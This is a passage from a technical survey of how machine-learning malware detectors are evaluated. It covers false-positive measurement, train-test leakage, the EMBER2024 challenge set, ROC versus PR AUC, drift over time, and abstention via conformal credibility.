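Nguyen and colleagues consider a reported TPR unreliable if the test set is too small to produce about 100 false positives at the chosen FPR. The last row of the Sophos table does not meet their own standard. An FPR of 0.001% is one harmless file in 100,000, so 100 false positives would require about ten million harmless files. The Sophos test set has 2.83 million, enough for about 28 false positives, and the neural network produced 12.

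The rule follows from how much counts vary by chance. If a threshold flags k harmless files, another sample of the same size would typically give a count that differs by about √k. The 95% range extends roughly twice as far, or 2/√k as a share of the count. With 100 false positives the measured FPR is good to within about 20%, and with 16 to within 50%. Berlin turns this into a formula for the number of harmless files, n, needed to measure a target FPR p to within a relative error r:

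n ≈ 4 / (r² × p)

| Target FPR | Within 50% | Within 25% | Within 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,600 | 6,400 | 40,000 |
| 0.1% | 16,000 | 64,000 | 400,000 |
| 0.01% | 160,000 | 640,000 | 4 million |
| 0.001% | 1.6 million | 6.4 million | 40 million |

Joyce and colleagues point out that many detection tasks need a false positive rate below 0.1% and therefore very large test sets. Their test set has 303,000 harmless files, which would produce about 300 false positives at a rate of 0.1% but only three at 0.001%.

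A vendor that merely wants assurance that the FPR stays below a limit can manage with fewer. *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)* (2016) takes its name from two statisticians who proposed capping one kind of error and then minimising the other. If a cut-off has a true FPR of α, the chance that none of n harmless files reaches it is (1 − α)^n. To keep the risk of exceeding the limit α below δ, a vendor needs at least

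n = log δ / log(1 − α)

harmless files. For a limit of 0.001% and a risk of 5%, this comes to about 300,000. With this minimum number, however, the threshold has to lie above the score of every harmless file in the sample. A single odd program with a very high score could then force the vendor to give up much of the detection.

A test on a small number of harmless files can't show that the false positive rate (FPR) is very low, even if the detector flags none of them. *Increasing the effectiveness of threat detection* (Abedlhussain and Lyapuntsova, 2026) reports no false positives on 119 harmless files and calculates that the true FPR could still be as high as 3.05%.

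All these calculations treat the harmless files as independent draws from the population of files the detector will scan. Real collections may contain hundreds of versions of the same installer, and a classifier tends to get them all right or all wrong. Ten million files can therefore provide less evidence than ten million independent draws would. AV-Comparatives allows for this in its tests by counting all of a product's false alarms on one application as a single false alarm.

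### One score, several thresholds

Deleting a harmless file does more damage than adding a line to a log, so it makes sense to give each response its own threshold. Suppose that letting malware run costs 1,000 on average and that blocking a harmless program costs 100. An analyst can examine a file for 10 and always gets it right. If p is the probability that a file is malicious, the expected costs are:

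- allowing the file: 1,000 × p
- blocking it: 100 × (1 − p)
- referring it to an analyst: 10

Allowing the file is cheapest if p is below 1%, blocking is cheapest if p is above 90%, and referral is cheapest in between. If the analyst cost more than about 91 per file, referral would never be the cheapest option, and a single threshold at p = 9% would be best. Users can restore quarantined files. If that reduces the cost of a mistaken block from 100 to 20, quarantining is cheaper than a referral costing 10 when p is above 50%.

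These costs are invented, and operators seldom know p, so they are more likely to set each threshold by its FPR. Berlin gives the example of blocking at 0.1%, alerting at 1% and escalating at 10%. His method converts a classifier's scores to a fixed scale on which 0.3 stands for an FPR of 1%, 0.5 for 0.1% and 0.7 for 0.01%. A score of 0.5 on this scale means that one harmless file in 1,000 scores at least as high. It doesn't directly measure the probability that the file is malicious. Each retrained model gets its own conversion, so customers can keep their thresholds. Cisco warns that without such a conversion, an update could silently raise the false alarm rate from one per 1,000 harmless requests to one per 200.

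Deferring a file to a second examination helps only if that examination is better than the first. *Don't Trust Us* used two thresholds and deferred the apps that scored between them. It then ran 50 of the deferred malicious apps in a commercial sandbox without user interaction, and the sandbox identified only 7 as malicious.

The second stage also needs enough capacity for the files it receives. Abedlhussain and Lyapuntsova trained classifiers on malware from one collection, tested them on malware from another, and sent uncertain files to a sandbox. Their first policy blocked 54% of the malware and sent 48% of all files to the sandbox. They then set the blocking threshold to block at most eight harmless files from the training data, each scored by a model that had not trained on it. This policy blocked 82% of the malware and sent 21% of all files to the sandbox.

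The counts show, however, that the sandbox received every file the classifier did not block, including all 119 harmless ones. The sandbox's share was as low as a fifth of the files only because 96% of the test set was malware. On an ordinary network, where nearly all files are harmless, the same policy would send nearly every file to the sandbox.

### Sensitivity levels in products

Administrators of security products usually choose among named levels instead of numerical thresholds. Trend Micro offers four, from Cautious, which acts only when the model's confidence is high, to Extra Aggressive, which acts at the lowest confidence. ESET's *Protections* lists Cautious, Balanced and Aggressive. ESET calls a more sensitive setting a "higher" threshold, even though it corresponds to a lower cut-off score.

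Both companies, like their competitor CrowdStrike, separate reporting a file from acting on it. CrowdStrike's *How to Prevent Malware Infections with Falcon Endpoint Protection* explains that a customer can get alerts about files that are only slightly suspicious but block a file only when the model's confidence is very high. The sample configuration in CrowdStrike's *prevention_policy_windows* mostly sets detection to Moderate and prevention to Cautious. CrowdStrike and Trend Micro don't allow prevention to be more aggressive than detection, because the product would then block files it had not detected.

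ESET says that more sensitive settings raise both the detection rate and the chance of false alarms, and it recommends the Balanced setting for most customers. Trend Micro recommends the Moderate level for Vision One and warns that higher levels can fill the logs with nonessential entries and slow computers.

Microsoft's *Specify the cloud protection level* describes the default level of Defender, the antivirus program built into Windows, as providing strong detection without a greater risk of flagging legitimate files. The High level can produce more false positives, and High+ may also slow the computer. The strictest level, Zero tolerance, blocks all unknown executables, even those with low malware scores.

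Official advice on this setting differs. A US military security guide, reproduced in STIG Viewer's *Microsoft Defender AV must set cloud protection level to High* (2026), requires High. The industry benchmark in Tenable's *Ensure 'Select cloud protection level' is set to Enabled* recommends Moderate and accepts anything stricter.

These guides describe the levels in words and don't give their FPRs, so a customer has to estimate the FPR by trying a level. ESET advises companies to spend up to a week identifying false alarms and excluding the affected files, then to test the final settings on some of their computers before applying them to the rest. At the rate of new programs that Saxe and Berlin observed, a company with 1,000 computers would get about 35 false alarms in that week at an FPR of 0.1%. At an FPR of 0.001%, it would probably get none, so a week is too short to measure an FPR that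 low.

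## Recognising known malware and detecting new malware

Most test sets contain both familiar and new malware, so a true positive rate (TPR) can reflect memorisation as well as the ability to generalise. To separate the two, researchers need to measure how new each test file is.

### Degrees of novelty

A cryptographic hash identifies only exact copies. To find near-duplicates, researchers use similarity hashes such as Trend Micro's TLSH, which give similar files similar hashes. The distance between two TLSH hashes is close to 0 when the files have nearly the same bytes. *Half-Moon Cookie* (2026) points out that the accuracy of such comparisons depends on the largest distance that counts as a match. Joyce and colleagues set this limit at 30. When the designers of TLSH tested that value, it wrongly matched about one in 55,000 pairs of unrelated files.

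Two files can also have different bytes but identical features, because features leave out most of a file's contents. This gives five degrees of novelty:

| Test file | What a correct detection shows |
|---|---|
| Identical to a training file | The detector remembers the file, which a list of hashes could do without any learning |
| Near-duplicate of a training file | The detector tolerates small changes, but a similarity search might have found the file too |
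| Different file with the same features as a training file | The classifier remembers the training file, since it cannot tell the two apart |
| New variant of a known family, with different features | The classifier can generalise from a program's relatives |
| Member of a new family | The classifier has learned something that malware of separate origins has in common |

The boundary between known and new malware is not sharp. A small edit can change many of a file's features, and a "new" family may contain code borrowed from an old one.

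Two files from the same malware family can be much less alike than two near-duplicates. Larson and Leach (2026), in *Measuring Duplication, Leakage, and Rendering Dependence in Malware-as-Image Benchmarks*, compared files from MOTIF, a collection of 3,095 malicious Windows programs from 454 families. Pairs that looked the same or almost the same when drawn as images had median TLSH distances of 1 to 4. Other pairs from the same family had a median distance of 280, not far below the 390 for pairs from different families. A search with a distance limit of 30 therefore finds near-duplicates but misses most other members of the family.

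### Copies in Android tests

Train-test leakage occurs when test examples repeat training examples, so a classifier can label them correctly by memorising the training examples. *The Impact of Train-Test Leakage on Machine Learning-based Android Malware Detection* (Liu, Caragea and colleagues, 2024) measured its effect in two studies. Both studies trained classifiers on older apps and tested them on newer ones, which is good practice but does not prevent leakage, because developers keep releasing apps that closely resemble their old ones.

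In the first study, Liu and colleagues reran a 2023 method by Chen, Ding and Wagner. The method's neural network first trains on a year of apps. Each month, analysts label the new apps it is least certain about, and it trains on those before classifying the next month's apps. Liu and colleagues counted a test app as leaked if its features exactly matched those of any app already in the training data. They found that about 10–40% of the test apps in the APIGraph dataset and 10–30% of those in AndroZoo were leaked.

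They then left the trained models unchanged and removed the leaked apps from the test. On AndroZoo, with the smallest labelling budget of 50 apps a month, the results for the new method were:

| | All test apps | Without leaked apps |
|---|---|---|
| F1 score | 79.3% | 56.8% |
| Malware missed | 29.8% | 55.7% |
| Harmless apps flagged | 0.53% | 0.47% |
| Balanced accuracy | 84.8% | 71.9% |

The F1 score combines the TPR with precision, the share of alerts that are right:

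F1 = 2 × precision × TPR / (precision + TPR)

Precision depends on prevalence, so removing many malicious apps from a test can lower F1 even if the classifier handles the remaining apps just as well. Liu and colleagues therefore also calculated balanced accuracy, the average of the TPR and the share of harmless apps passed, which does not depend on prevalence. It fell by 13 points, so the change in prevalence can't explain the whole drop in F1.

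The miss rates suggest that nearly half of the malware was leaked, even though leaked apps made up at most about 30% of the test. Malware authors may reuse their work more than other developers do. *Towards a Fair Comparison and Realistic Evaluation Framework of Android Malware Detectors* (2022) describes a similar imbalance. Filtering out very similar apps removed almost half of the malware in the paper's dataset but far fewer of the harmless apps, and most of the detectors did worse on the filtered test set.

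Leakage also distorted comparisons between methods and made analysts' labelling look less useful than it was. Without leakage, the new method's lead in F1 over the best earlier method shrank from 15.9 points to 2.6. Raising the number of labels from 50 to 400 a month improved F1 by only 5 points on the full test but by 17 points on the unfamiliar apps, although the set of unfamiliar apps differed slightly between the two labelling levels.

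On APIGraph, F1 at the smallest budget fell only from 89.4% to 86.1%, although this dataset had at least as much leakage. The amount of leakage therefore does not determine how much it inflates a result. Removing familiar apps makes little difference if the classifier also does well on unfamiliar ones.

### When removing copies changes the winner

In their second study, Liu and colleagues compared a random forest with a graph neural network on Google Play apps from 2018 to 2021, 6% of which were malicious. The forest used 2,970 features, and the network used a graph of the possible paths through each app's code. Deciding whether two large graphs are identical is hard, so for the network they compared the numerical summaries it computed from the graphs. They counted a test app as leaked if its summary was almost the same as a training app's. Often, more than half of the test apps were leaked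 by one measure or the other.

The forest had the higher F1 in all eight test periods. Without the leaked apps, the network had the higher F1 in seven of them. These are the results for the first period:

| Test apps | Model | Malware missed | Harmless apps flagged | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | Random forest | 15.8% | 0.01% | 91.3% |
| All | Graph network | 16.9% | 2.25% | 76.2% |
| Unfamiliar only | Random forest | 72.8% | 0.03% | 42.4% |
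| Unfamiliar only | Graph network | 40.2% | 2.18% | 50.7% |

The forest was better at recognising known apps, and the network was better at generalising to new ones. But the network also flagged far more harmless apps in this period, so part of its advantage may come from a looser threshold. A looser threshold can't explain its advantage in the third period, when it missed slightly less of the unfamiliar malware than the forest (64% against 69%) and also flagged fewer harmless apps.

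Liu and colleagues defend choosing the model that does worse on the full test. A real detector has to judge familiar apps too, but they argue that signatures can catch known malware more efficiently, and that machine learning is useful mainly for the rest. To test this argument, they built a detector that first looks for training apps with the same or nearly the same representation as the new app. If it finds any, it uses their most common label. Otherwise it uses the trained model. With this matching step, the graph network did better on the full test than the random forest did with or without it.

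They built this detector only to measure how useful the models are, and they warn that it would be inefficient in practice because it has to keep track of every app used in training. Their argument also depends on the product being able to match known apps. Without that matching, the forest would have been the better choice of the two models, at least by F1.

### Different files, identical images

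Removing files with the same hash does not prevent leakage if the remaining files differ only in parts left out of the classifier's input. Larson and Leach found many such cases when they audited ten collections of malware images. Researchers usually make these images by turning each byte of a program into a grey pixel and arranging the pixels in rows. An image classifier then learns to recognise the program's family or type, or in a few cases whether it is malicious. Published accuracies are typically 97–99%.

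Two Android apps that differ only in their version number and signing certificate have different hashes, but images of their code are identical. In the MalNet-Tiny collection, no two apps had the same hash, yet 14.9% of the test images matched a training image pixel for pixel. Including near-identical images, the share was 36.2% in MalNet-Tiny and 50.6% in another collection, MaleVis. In a third collection, MaleX, Larson and Leach found 17,317 images that belonged to groups of identical images containing both malware and harmless programs, so a classifier that uses only the images cannot label all of them correctly.

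They retrained classifiers on seven of the collections after reducing each group of near-identical images to one. For their main network, accuracy fell by 3.7 to 10.5 percentage points on five collections and did not change significantly on the other two. Removing images also made the training sets smaller, which could have caused the drop, so they restored copies of training images but not copies of test images. This made the training sets up to 2.3 times as large but changed accuracy by at most 1.3 points, so most of the drop came from removing copies of test images from the training sets.

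In Malimg, one of the two unaffected collections, about a third of the test images had a near-duplicate in the training set. Removing the near-duplicates lowered the classifier's accuracy only from 99.6% to 99.1%, because it also recognised nearly all the other images. A simple model using 32-by-32-pixel versions of the images was right 98.4% of the time, so the task was easy with or without near-duplicates.

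Whether a file counts as new also depends on how the classifier represents it. Larson and Leach compared the feature vectors of the MOTIF programs and found that only 2.2% were near-duplicates. Removing these did not reduce accuracy. When they converted the same programs to images, 19.7% were near-duplicates, and removing them lowered accuracy by 10.5 points. They cite a 2021 study by Zhao and colleagues in which removing duplicates from Android feature datasets also left accuracy largely unchanged. But Liu and colleagues found large drops on AndroZoo, also with extracted features, so the difference between images and features can't fully explain these results. Leakage has to be measured separately for each combination of dataset and classifier.

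### Variants and new families

Even after duplicates are removed, a test set still mixes files related to the training files with unrelated ones. In *Phantomware*, Rullo (2026) tested how well MalConv, the network that reads raw bytes, detects malware families with only five training files each. It detected 510 of 570 other files (89%), ten from each of 57 such families. It detected all ten files in 34 families, but only one of the ten from Vflooder. A high average detection rate can therefore hide a family that the detector almost always misses.

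Rullo then added artificial examples of the families in which MalConv had missed files, and the total rose to 558. But the FPR also rose, from below 1% to between 1% and 8%. Lowering the threshold alone might have produced some of the improvement in the total.

Families missing from the training data are even harder to detect. Dambra and colleagues' static classifier was 95.7% accurate on known families and 81.5% accurate on unseen ones. The accuracy of their dynamic classifier fell less, from 92.9% to 89.8%. They think static features work partly like signatures, identifying known programs precisely, while behavioural features generalise better to new ones.

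The choice of training files mattered too. Dambra and colleagues also trained a static classifier on very unequal numbers of files per family, with many families represented by a single file. On test files with the same distribution, it did as well as before, scoring 96.0%, but it scored only 65.3% on unseen families. The unequal training set was less than a tenth the size of the original collection, so the imbalance may not be the only reason for the lower score.

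*Trident* (2026) describes a malicious program with new static features but familiar behaviour. A classifier scored the file, which belonged to the fynloski family, at 0.36, probably because its training data contained no fynloski files. Behavioural rules flagged the same file because it did things that three older families also did.

A new malware family can also be hard to recognise as new if it resembles older malware. The system in *FARM* (2026) sorts malware into families and is meant to flag files that belong to none of them. It flagged 84% of the files from unseen families, but only 20% of those from one such family, vobfus. Vobfus often installs malware from two families that were in the training data, which may be why the system treated most of its files as familiar. This resemblance causes errors when a system has to name the family, but it could help a detector that only has to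 decide whether a file is malicious.

### EMBER2024 and its challenge set

Joyce and colleagues designed EMBER2024 to test ordinary, new and hard-to-detect malware separately. Each week for 64 weeks, from September 2023 to December 2024, they collected 50,500 files that were new to VirusTotal, half of them malicious. The files are mostly Windows programs, with some Android apps, Linux programs and PDF documents. Files from the first 52 weeks form the training set, and files from the last 12 form the test set.

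They used TLSH to discard near-duplicates within each week, but not between weeks. A test file from October can therefore be a near-copy of a training file from August, which means the ordinary test measures memorisation and generalisation together.

Two smaller groups of malware are more demanding. One consists of 2,709 test files from 75 families that do not occur in the training set. The other, the "challenge set", consists of 6,315 files that no antivirus product on VirusTotal detected at first but at least five detected later. Joyce and colleagues tested both groups alongside the 303,000 harmless files from the ordinary test:

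| Malicious files | Number | Malware share of test | ROC AUC | PR AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test set | 303,000 | 50% | 0.997 | 0.997 |
| New families | 2,709 | 0.9% | not given | 0.90 |
| Challenge set | 6,315 | 2.0% | 0.954 | 0.57 |

PR AUC is the area under the precision-recall curve, which plots precision against the TPR (also called recall) at every threshold. The classifier appears to perform badly on the challenge set when measured by PR AUC, even though ROC AUC makes the set look only slightly harder than the ordinary test.

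The challenge files come from all 64 weeks, including the training period, so they are not necessarily new, and some may belong to well-known families. Joyce and colleagues selected them because other detectors had missed them, which makes them harder to detect than typical new malware. Like an ordinary test set, the challenge set does not measure robustness.

### Why the two areas disagree

McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, express both areas as averages. Suppose we set the threshold at the score of each malicious file in turn and calculate the FPR and the precision each time. Then:

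ROC AUC = 1 − average FPR

PR AUC = average precision

On the ordinary test, the average FPR is 0.31%, so on average about 940 of the 303,000 harmless files score higher than a given malicious file. On the challenge set, it is 4.58%, or about 13,900 harmless files. That is nearly 15 times as many, but ROC AUC falls only from 0.997 to 0.954 because 13,900 is still a small share of 303,000.

The drop in PR AUC is partly due to the smaller share of malware. At an FPR of 1%, the classifier has a TPR of 94.48% and a precision of 98.9% on the ordinary test. If the test had only 6,315 malicious files, all just as easy to detect, the classifier would catch 5,966 of them at the same threshold and still flag 3,030 harmless files. Its precision would fall to 66%, even though neither the classifier nor the difficulty of the malware had changed. With 2,709 malicious files, its precision would be 46%.

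It is therefore unclear how much harder the new families were to detect than ordinary malware. Joyce and colleagues conclude that performance clearly degrades on them, but a PR AUC of 0.90 is impressive when malware makes up under 1% of the files. Precision can't exceed 47% at any threshold where the FPR is 1% or more, so the PR AUC could reach 0.90 only if the classifier caught at least about 80% of the new-family files at lower FPRs. A fairer comparison would test the classifier on 2,709 ordinary malicious files and the same harmless ones. For the challenge set, the drop in ROC AUC does show a real decline, because the proportion of malware in the test doesn't affect that measure.

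Researchers disagree about whether to use the area under the ROC curve or the area under the precision-recall curve (PR AUC) when one class is rare. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, argue that ROC plots of such data can mislead readers about how reliable a classifier is. McDermott and colleagues deny that rarity is a reason to prefer PR AUC and argue that the choice depends on which mistakes matter most.

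A ranking of four files shows the difference between ROC AUC and PR AUC. If the files are harmless, malicious, harmless and malicious, from highest score to lowest, the ROC AUC is 0.25 and the average precision, an estimate of PR AUC, is 0.50. Swapping either the top two files or the bottom two raises the ROC AUC to 0.50. But average precision rises to 0.75 if we swap the top two and only to 0.58 if we swap the bottom two. PR AUC gives more weight to harmless files with very high scores, which cause the false alarms at a strict threshold. It is therefore more relevant than ROC AUC to malware detection, where false alarms are a serious problem. The TPR at a fixed, low FPR measures performance at a strict threshold more directly, and it doesn't change with prevalence.

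The two measures can rank classifiers differently. Joyce and colleagues tested a classifier trained only on Android apps and another trained on all the file types, using the 256 malicious Android apps in the challenge set. The Android classifier had the higher ROC AUC, 0.910 against 0.870, but the lower PR AUC, 0.24 against 0.76. A company that chose by ROC AUC might well have bought the worse detector, although the exact figures are uncertain with so few malicious apps.

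### The value of recognising relatives

A detector that missed new families but recognised relatives of known malware would still stop a great deal of malware. Twelve families, each with more than 10,000 files, account for 34% of the malicious files in EMBER2024's training and test sets, even after near-duplicates within each week were removed. *Fuzzy Hashing as Perturbation-Consistent Adversarial Kernel Embedding* (2018) explains that most new malware files are slightly modified versions of known ones, because malware authors share code and make small changes to get past defences.

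Matching against known files can't detect all malware. The large TLSH distances within families suggest that many relatives are too different for a similarity search to find, so a classifier that catches them detects malware that matching would miss. Results on the ordinary test are encouraging, and Joyce and colleagues conclude that their classifier copes well with new versions of existing families over the 12 weeks after training, although longer gaps can be harder.

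However, the share of malicious files a detector catches does not measure how much harm it prevents. In a test set, a malware family repackaged 10,000 times counts as 10,000 files, while a program written to break into one company counts as one.

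## Confident errors as software changes over time

A classifier can make confident mistakes even if nobody has tried to fool it specifically. Malware authors write new programs and drop old ones, partly to evade antivirus products in general, and developers of harmless software adopt new system functions and code libraries. These changes, which researchers call drift, make the classifier's training data less and less representative of the files it classifies.

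*Transcending TRANSCEND* (Barbero, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2020) describes three forms of drift. Features can become more or less common, the prevalence of malware can change, and the same features can come to indicate something different about whether an app is malicious. For example, a new malware family may have features that previously occurred only in harmless apps. The classifier then has no basis for telling the two apart and may confidently label the whole family harmless.

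### Training on the past, testing on the future

Researchers have often tested malware classifiers by randomly splitting a collection of files into training and test sets. A file from March can then help classify one from January, which is impossible in real use. The training set also contains members of nearly every malware family in the test set, including families that would have been new when the test files appeared.

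*TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) measured how much this inflates results, using 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, a tenth of them malicious. It tested Drebin, a linear classifier (distinct from the dataset of the same name), and MaMaDroid, a random forest that uses patterns in how functions call each other. With random splits, Drebin had an F1 of 91% and MaMaDroid 83%. When they were trained on apps from 2014 and tested on apps from the next two years, Drebin's F1 fell to 58% and MaMaDroid's to 32%.

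An unrealistically high share of malware in the data can hide this decline. When malware made up 90% of both the training and test apps, F1 in the time-ordered test was 94% for Drebin and 96% for MaMaDroid. A program that flagged every app would score 95% on the same test.

The harmless and malicious apps also have to come from the same period. If the harmless ones are newer, a classifier can do well by checking for recently introduced system functions, even though their presence doesn't indicate whether an app is malicious.

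### Hypercube

Even time-ordered tests can give very different results on different datasets. *Beyond the TESSERACT* (Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues, 2025) compared five detectors on two datasets, APIGraph and Transcendent, using apps from 2014 to 2018. Both datasets follow the earlier rules, but all five detectors did better on APIGraph. Drebin, for example, had an average F1 of 88% on APIGraph and 72% on Transcendent when trained on one year and tested on the next.

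One likely reason is that the harmless apps and the malware came from different sources. Nearly all of APIGraph's harmless apps were on Google Play, but 82% of its malware came from VirusShare, so a classifier could do well by recognising the source. Chow and colleagues tested this effect by taking harmless apps from one source and malware from another, using Google Play and a group of smaller markets. HCC, the 2023 method by Chen, Ding and Wagner, had an F1 of 94% when each class came from the same source in the test as in training, but 8% when the test sources were swapped.

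APIGraph also counts an app as malware only if at least 15 antivirus products flag it, which leaves out malware that is hard to recognise. Rebuilding the dataset with a minimum of two products lowered HCC's average F1 from 84% to 77%. Scores also depend on the years chosen. On the Transcendent dataset, a detector called MalScan had an F1 of 42% when trained on 2015 and tested on 2016, but 83% when trained on 2017 and tested on 2018.

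Chow and colleagues built their own dataset, Hypercube, using only apps from Google Play, and dated them by when they appeared there. They required two detections to label an app as malware and included nine harmless apps for each malicious one. On data from 2021 to 2023 sampled this way, the five detectors' average F1 ranged from 27% to 46%. *More Is Never Less* (2026), which tests a defence against both drift and evasion, calls Hypercube the least biased public dataset for Android malware detection. However, Hypercube's 10% share of malware relies on an estimate from 2019, and its sampling may leave out rare families.

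### Two ways to decide when to abstain

The two-threshold detectors described earlier abstain based on the classifier's own score, so they still let through new spyware that scores 0.01.

Barbero and colleagues built a system, also called Transcendent, that uses conformal credibility instead. Credibility measures how typical a file is of the class that the classifier predicted for it. The system needs a set of labelled calibration apps and a way to measure how unusual an app is. For a linear classifier, this can be how close the app lies to the boundary between the two classes, since clear cases lie further away. Then:

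credibility = (calibration apps of the predicted class that are at least as unusual) / (all calibration apps of that class)

Suppose the classifier judges an app harmless, and 30 of 1,000 harmless calibration apps are at least as unusual as that app. The verdict's credibility is 0.03, but this is not the probability that the verdict is right. If the cut-off for harmless verdicts is 0.10, the detector abstains because the credibility is below it. Malicious verdicts have a separate cut-off.

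With this measure of unusualness, credibility ranks the apps within each predicted class in the same order as the classifier's own score, but it changes how the two classes compare. A detected app may lie close to the boundary and still be typical of malware, so the detector keeps its verdict.

Barbero and colleagues trained Drebin on apps from 2014 and tested it on apps from the next 48 months without retraining. Its average F1 was at most 48%. When they withheld verdicts with low credibility, F1 on the remaining apps was between 76% and 95%, depending on how they calibrated the system. When they used the classifier's own probabilities to decide which verdicts to withhold, F1 was only 39% to 53%. They had aimed to withhold fewer than 15% of verdicts, or about 20 a day, but withheld an average of 26 a day as drift increased.

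In two of the three versions, F1 on the withheld apps was zero, which means the classifier had caught none of the malware among them. Barbero and colleagues conclude that all these verdicts would have been wrong. But F1 doesn't count harmless apps that a classifier correctly passes, so analysts may still have spent some of their time on harmless apps that it had judged correctly.

The advantage of credibility over the classifier's own probabilities also depends on drift. Barbero and colleagues found those probabilities much more useful on a collection of PDF files that changed little over time than on the Android apps.

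### Thirty months of Android apps

In October 2026, Herzog and colleagues revised their study of Android detectors to cover an extended version of the Hypercube dataset, with 224,965 apps from 2021 to 2024. Their evaluation method, AURORA, tests whether a detector's confidence separates right verdicts from wrong ones and keeps doing so over time.

Herzog and colleagues trained ten detectors on the apps from 2021 and then updated them monthly, much as Chen, Ding and Wagner did, with labels for 400 of the apps the detectors were most uncertain about. Two of the detectors had two confidence measures each, and the team added four versions of Drebin and DeepDrebin that used conformal credibility, for a total of sixteen measures. The results cover the 30 months from July 2022.

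A risk-coverage curve shows how useful a confidence measure is. Coverage is the share of files on which the detector gives a verdict, starting with those it is most confident about. Risk is the share of these verdicts that are wrong. Suppose two of a detector's ten verdicts are wrong. If they are the two least confident, the risk is zero up to a coverage of 80% and then rises to 20% at full coverage. If one is the most confident verdict and the other the least confident, the risk is 100% at a coverage of 10%, 20% at a coverage of 50% and 11% at a coverage of 90%. If confidence had nothing to do with correctness, the risk would be about 20% at any coverage.

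The detector from *DRMD* (2025), a neural network that learns by trial and error both to classify and to abstain, had the highest F1, 43.5%. But it was wrong on 13.0% of the most confident 1% of its verdicts. Verdicts picked at random would have had an error rate of about 8.1%, the median for the sixteen measures. Among the most confident 10%, the error rate was down to 5.5%, so the problem was concentrated among the detector's most confident verdicts. One per cent of a month's apps is only 17 to 56, although the 13.0% figure is an average over 30 months and five training runs.

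CADE, which measures how far an app lies from the centre of each known class, did worse. When this distance was used as the confidence measure, 16.8% of its most confident 1% of predictions were wrong, and its risk stayed above the random level up to a coverage of about 35%. Many of its errors were therefore on apps that looked typical. New malware that resembles ordinary apps would produce this pattern. Some apps may also have been mislabelled, since two detections are fairly weak evidence that an app is malicious.

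For each of the sixteen measures, the 400 apps ranked most uncertain included at most 30.6% of a month's errors. In a month with 3,400 apps and an error rate of 8.1%, there would be about 275 errors, few enough for a perfect ranking to include them all in the 400. The best measure would include about 84, and a random selection of 400 apps would include about 32.

Even with the monthly labels, every detector's F1 fell by 0.8 to 1.6 percentage points a month. Most of the confidence measures also got worse at separating right verdicts from wrong ones. The extended version of *TESSERACT* (2024) had already warned that retraining may not keep a classifier's performance consistent.

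### How abstention can lower F1

Herzog and colleagues then had the detectors abstain on their most uncertain apps, with thresholds meant to withhold 400 verdicts a month. For nine of the sixteen measures, F1 was lower on the remaining apps than on all apps. The table shows six of the measures:

| Detector | Confidence measure | F1 on all apps | F1 on accepted apps |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRMD | Own score | 43.5% | 43.6% |
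| DeepDrebin | Own score | 38.5% | 31.1% |
| DeepDrebin | Conformal credibility | 38.4% | 45.4% |
| HCC | Own score | 39.1% | 25.8% |
| HCC | Comparison with similar training apps | 39.1% | 43.2% |
| Random forest | Own score | 37.8% | 24.7% |

The two HCC rows have identical verdicts, so their results differ only because the detector withholds different ones. The detector's own score was better at finding errors. The 400 apps it ranked as most uncertain contained 27.4% of them, against 17.2% for the other measure.

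For example, suppose a detector judges 1,000 apps, of which 100 are malicious. It catches 60, misses 40 and flags 20 harmless apps, which gives an F1 of 67%. It then abstains on 50 apps, including 20 of its 60 errors. F1 falls to 60% if the other 30 are malicious apps it had caught, but rises to 75% if they are harmless apps it had passed. The error rate on the accepted apps is 4.2% in both cases.

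Drebin's results fit this explanation. The classifier's own score and its credibility ranked errors about equally well, but abstaining based on the score lowered F1 by 7.3 points, while abstaining based on credibility raised it by about 6. The malware that Drebin catches may often lie near the decision boundary, where the classifier's own score is low in confidence. Credibility compares this malware with other malware, so the detector is less likely to abstain on it.

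A lower F1 on the accepted apps doesn't necessarily mean that more malware gets through. An analyst may confirm a detection that the detector withheld, but this takes time the analyst could have spent on malware the detector missed.

The thresholds also failed to produce the intended workload. Herzog and colleagues reset them every month so that each detector would have withheld an average of 400 verdicts a month over the previous six months. Using their own scores, DeepDrebin withheld an average of 333 a month and CADE withheld 993. Thirteen of the measures withheld too few, partly because the number of new apps fell from about 5,600 a month to 1,700 while the thresholds were based on earlier, busier months. Thresholds that stayed fixed after June 2022 did worse, with monthly averages ranging from 104 to 1,159.

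### Where uncertainty works better

Newer files are not always harder to classify. Yumlembam, Issac and Jacob (2025), in *Enhancing Decision-Making in Windows PE Malware Classification During Dataset Shifts*, combined boosted decision trees with ten neural networks and trained them on EMBER files from 2017 and 2018. On BODMAS, a collection of Windows programs from August 2019 to September 2020, F1 was still 99.1%. But on UCSB, which consists largely of packed programs, accuracy fell to 72%, and the classifier missed 29% of the malware.

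Yumlembam and colleagues then tested ways to withhold wrong verdicts. They used conformal credibility, but measured how unusual a file was by the ten networks' uncertainty instead of a single probability. One version averages the networks' scores and measures how close the average is to 0.5. If five networks score a file 0 and five score it 1, each network is certain, but the average is 0.5, the most uncertain score possible. On the packed programs, such measures reduced the rate at which the system accepted wrong verdicts from 22.8% to 16%.

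Herzog and colleagues also found better results on three older Android datasets. These are the figures for DeepDrebin's own score, again with 400 new labels a month:

| Dataset | F1 on all apps | Errors among the 400 most uncertain apps | Expected by chance | Change in F1 from abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypercube | 38.5% | 30.3% | 11.7% | −7.4 points |
| AndroZoo | 69.7% | 64.0% | 37.0% | +11.0 points |
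| Transcendent | 89.9% | 60.5% | 15.4% | +4.5 points |
| APIGraph | 92.8% | 70.6% | 11.8% | +3.3 points |

The AndroZoo figures look better partly because the 400 apps that the detector handed over were more than a third of a typical month's total. APIGraph contains malware that many products recognise, and its apps come from different sources, which may also help a classifier. The training procedures also differed somewhat between Hypercube and the older datasets.

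Retraining also worked far better on some datasets than on others. On Transcendent, Drebin had an F1 of 83% with 400 new labels a month, compared with at most 48% in the earlier test without retraining. On Hypercube, the same number of labels gave it an F1 of only 30%.

The kind of change probably also matters. Packing alters much of what a static classifier measures, so a packed file can look unusual even when the classifier mislabels it. Nguyen and colleagues similarly found that Windows files from new families tend to get higher uncertainty scores. But if a new malicious app has the same features as thousands of harmless ones, neither the classifier's own score nor its credibility gives a reason to abstain.

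## Why a modified file can change the verdict

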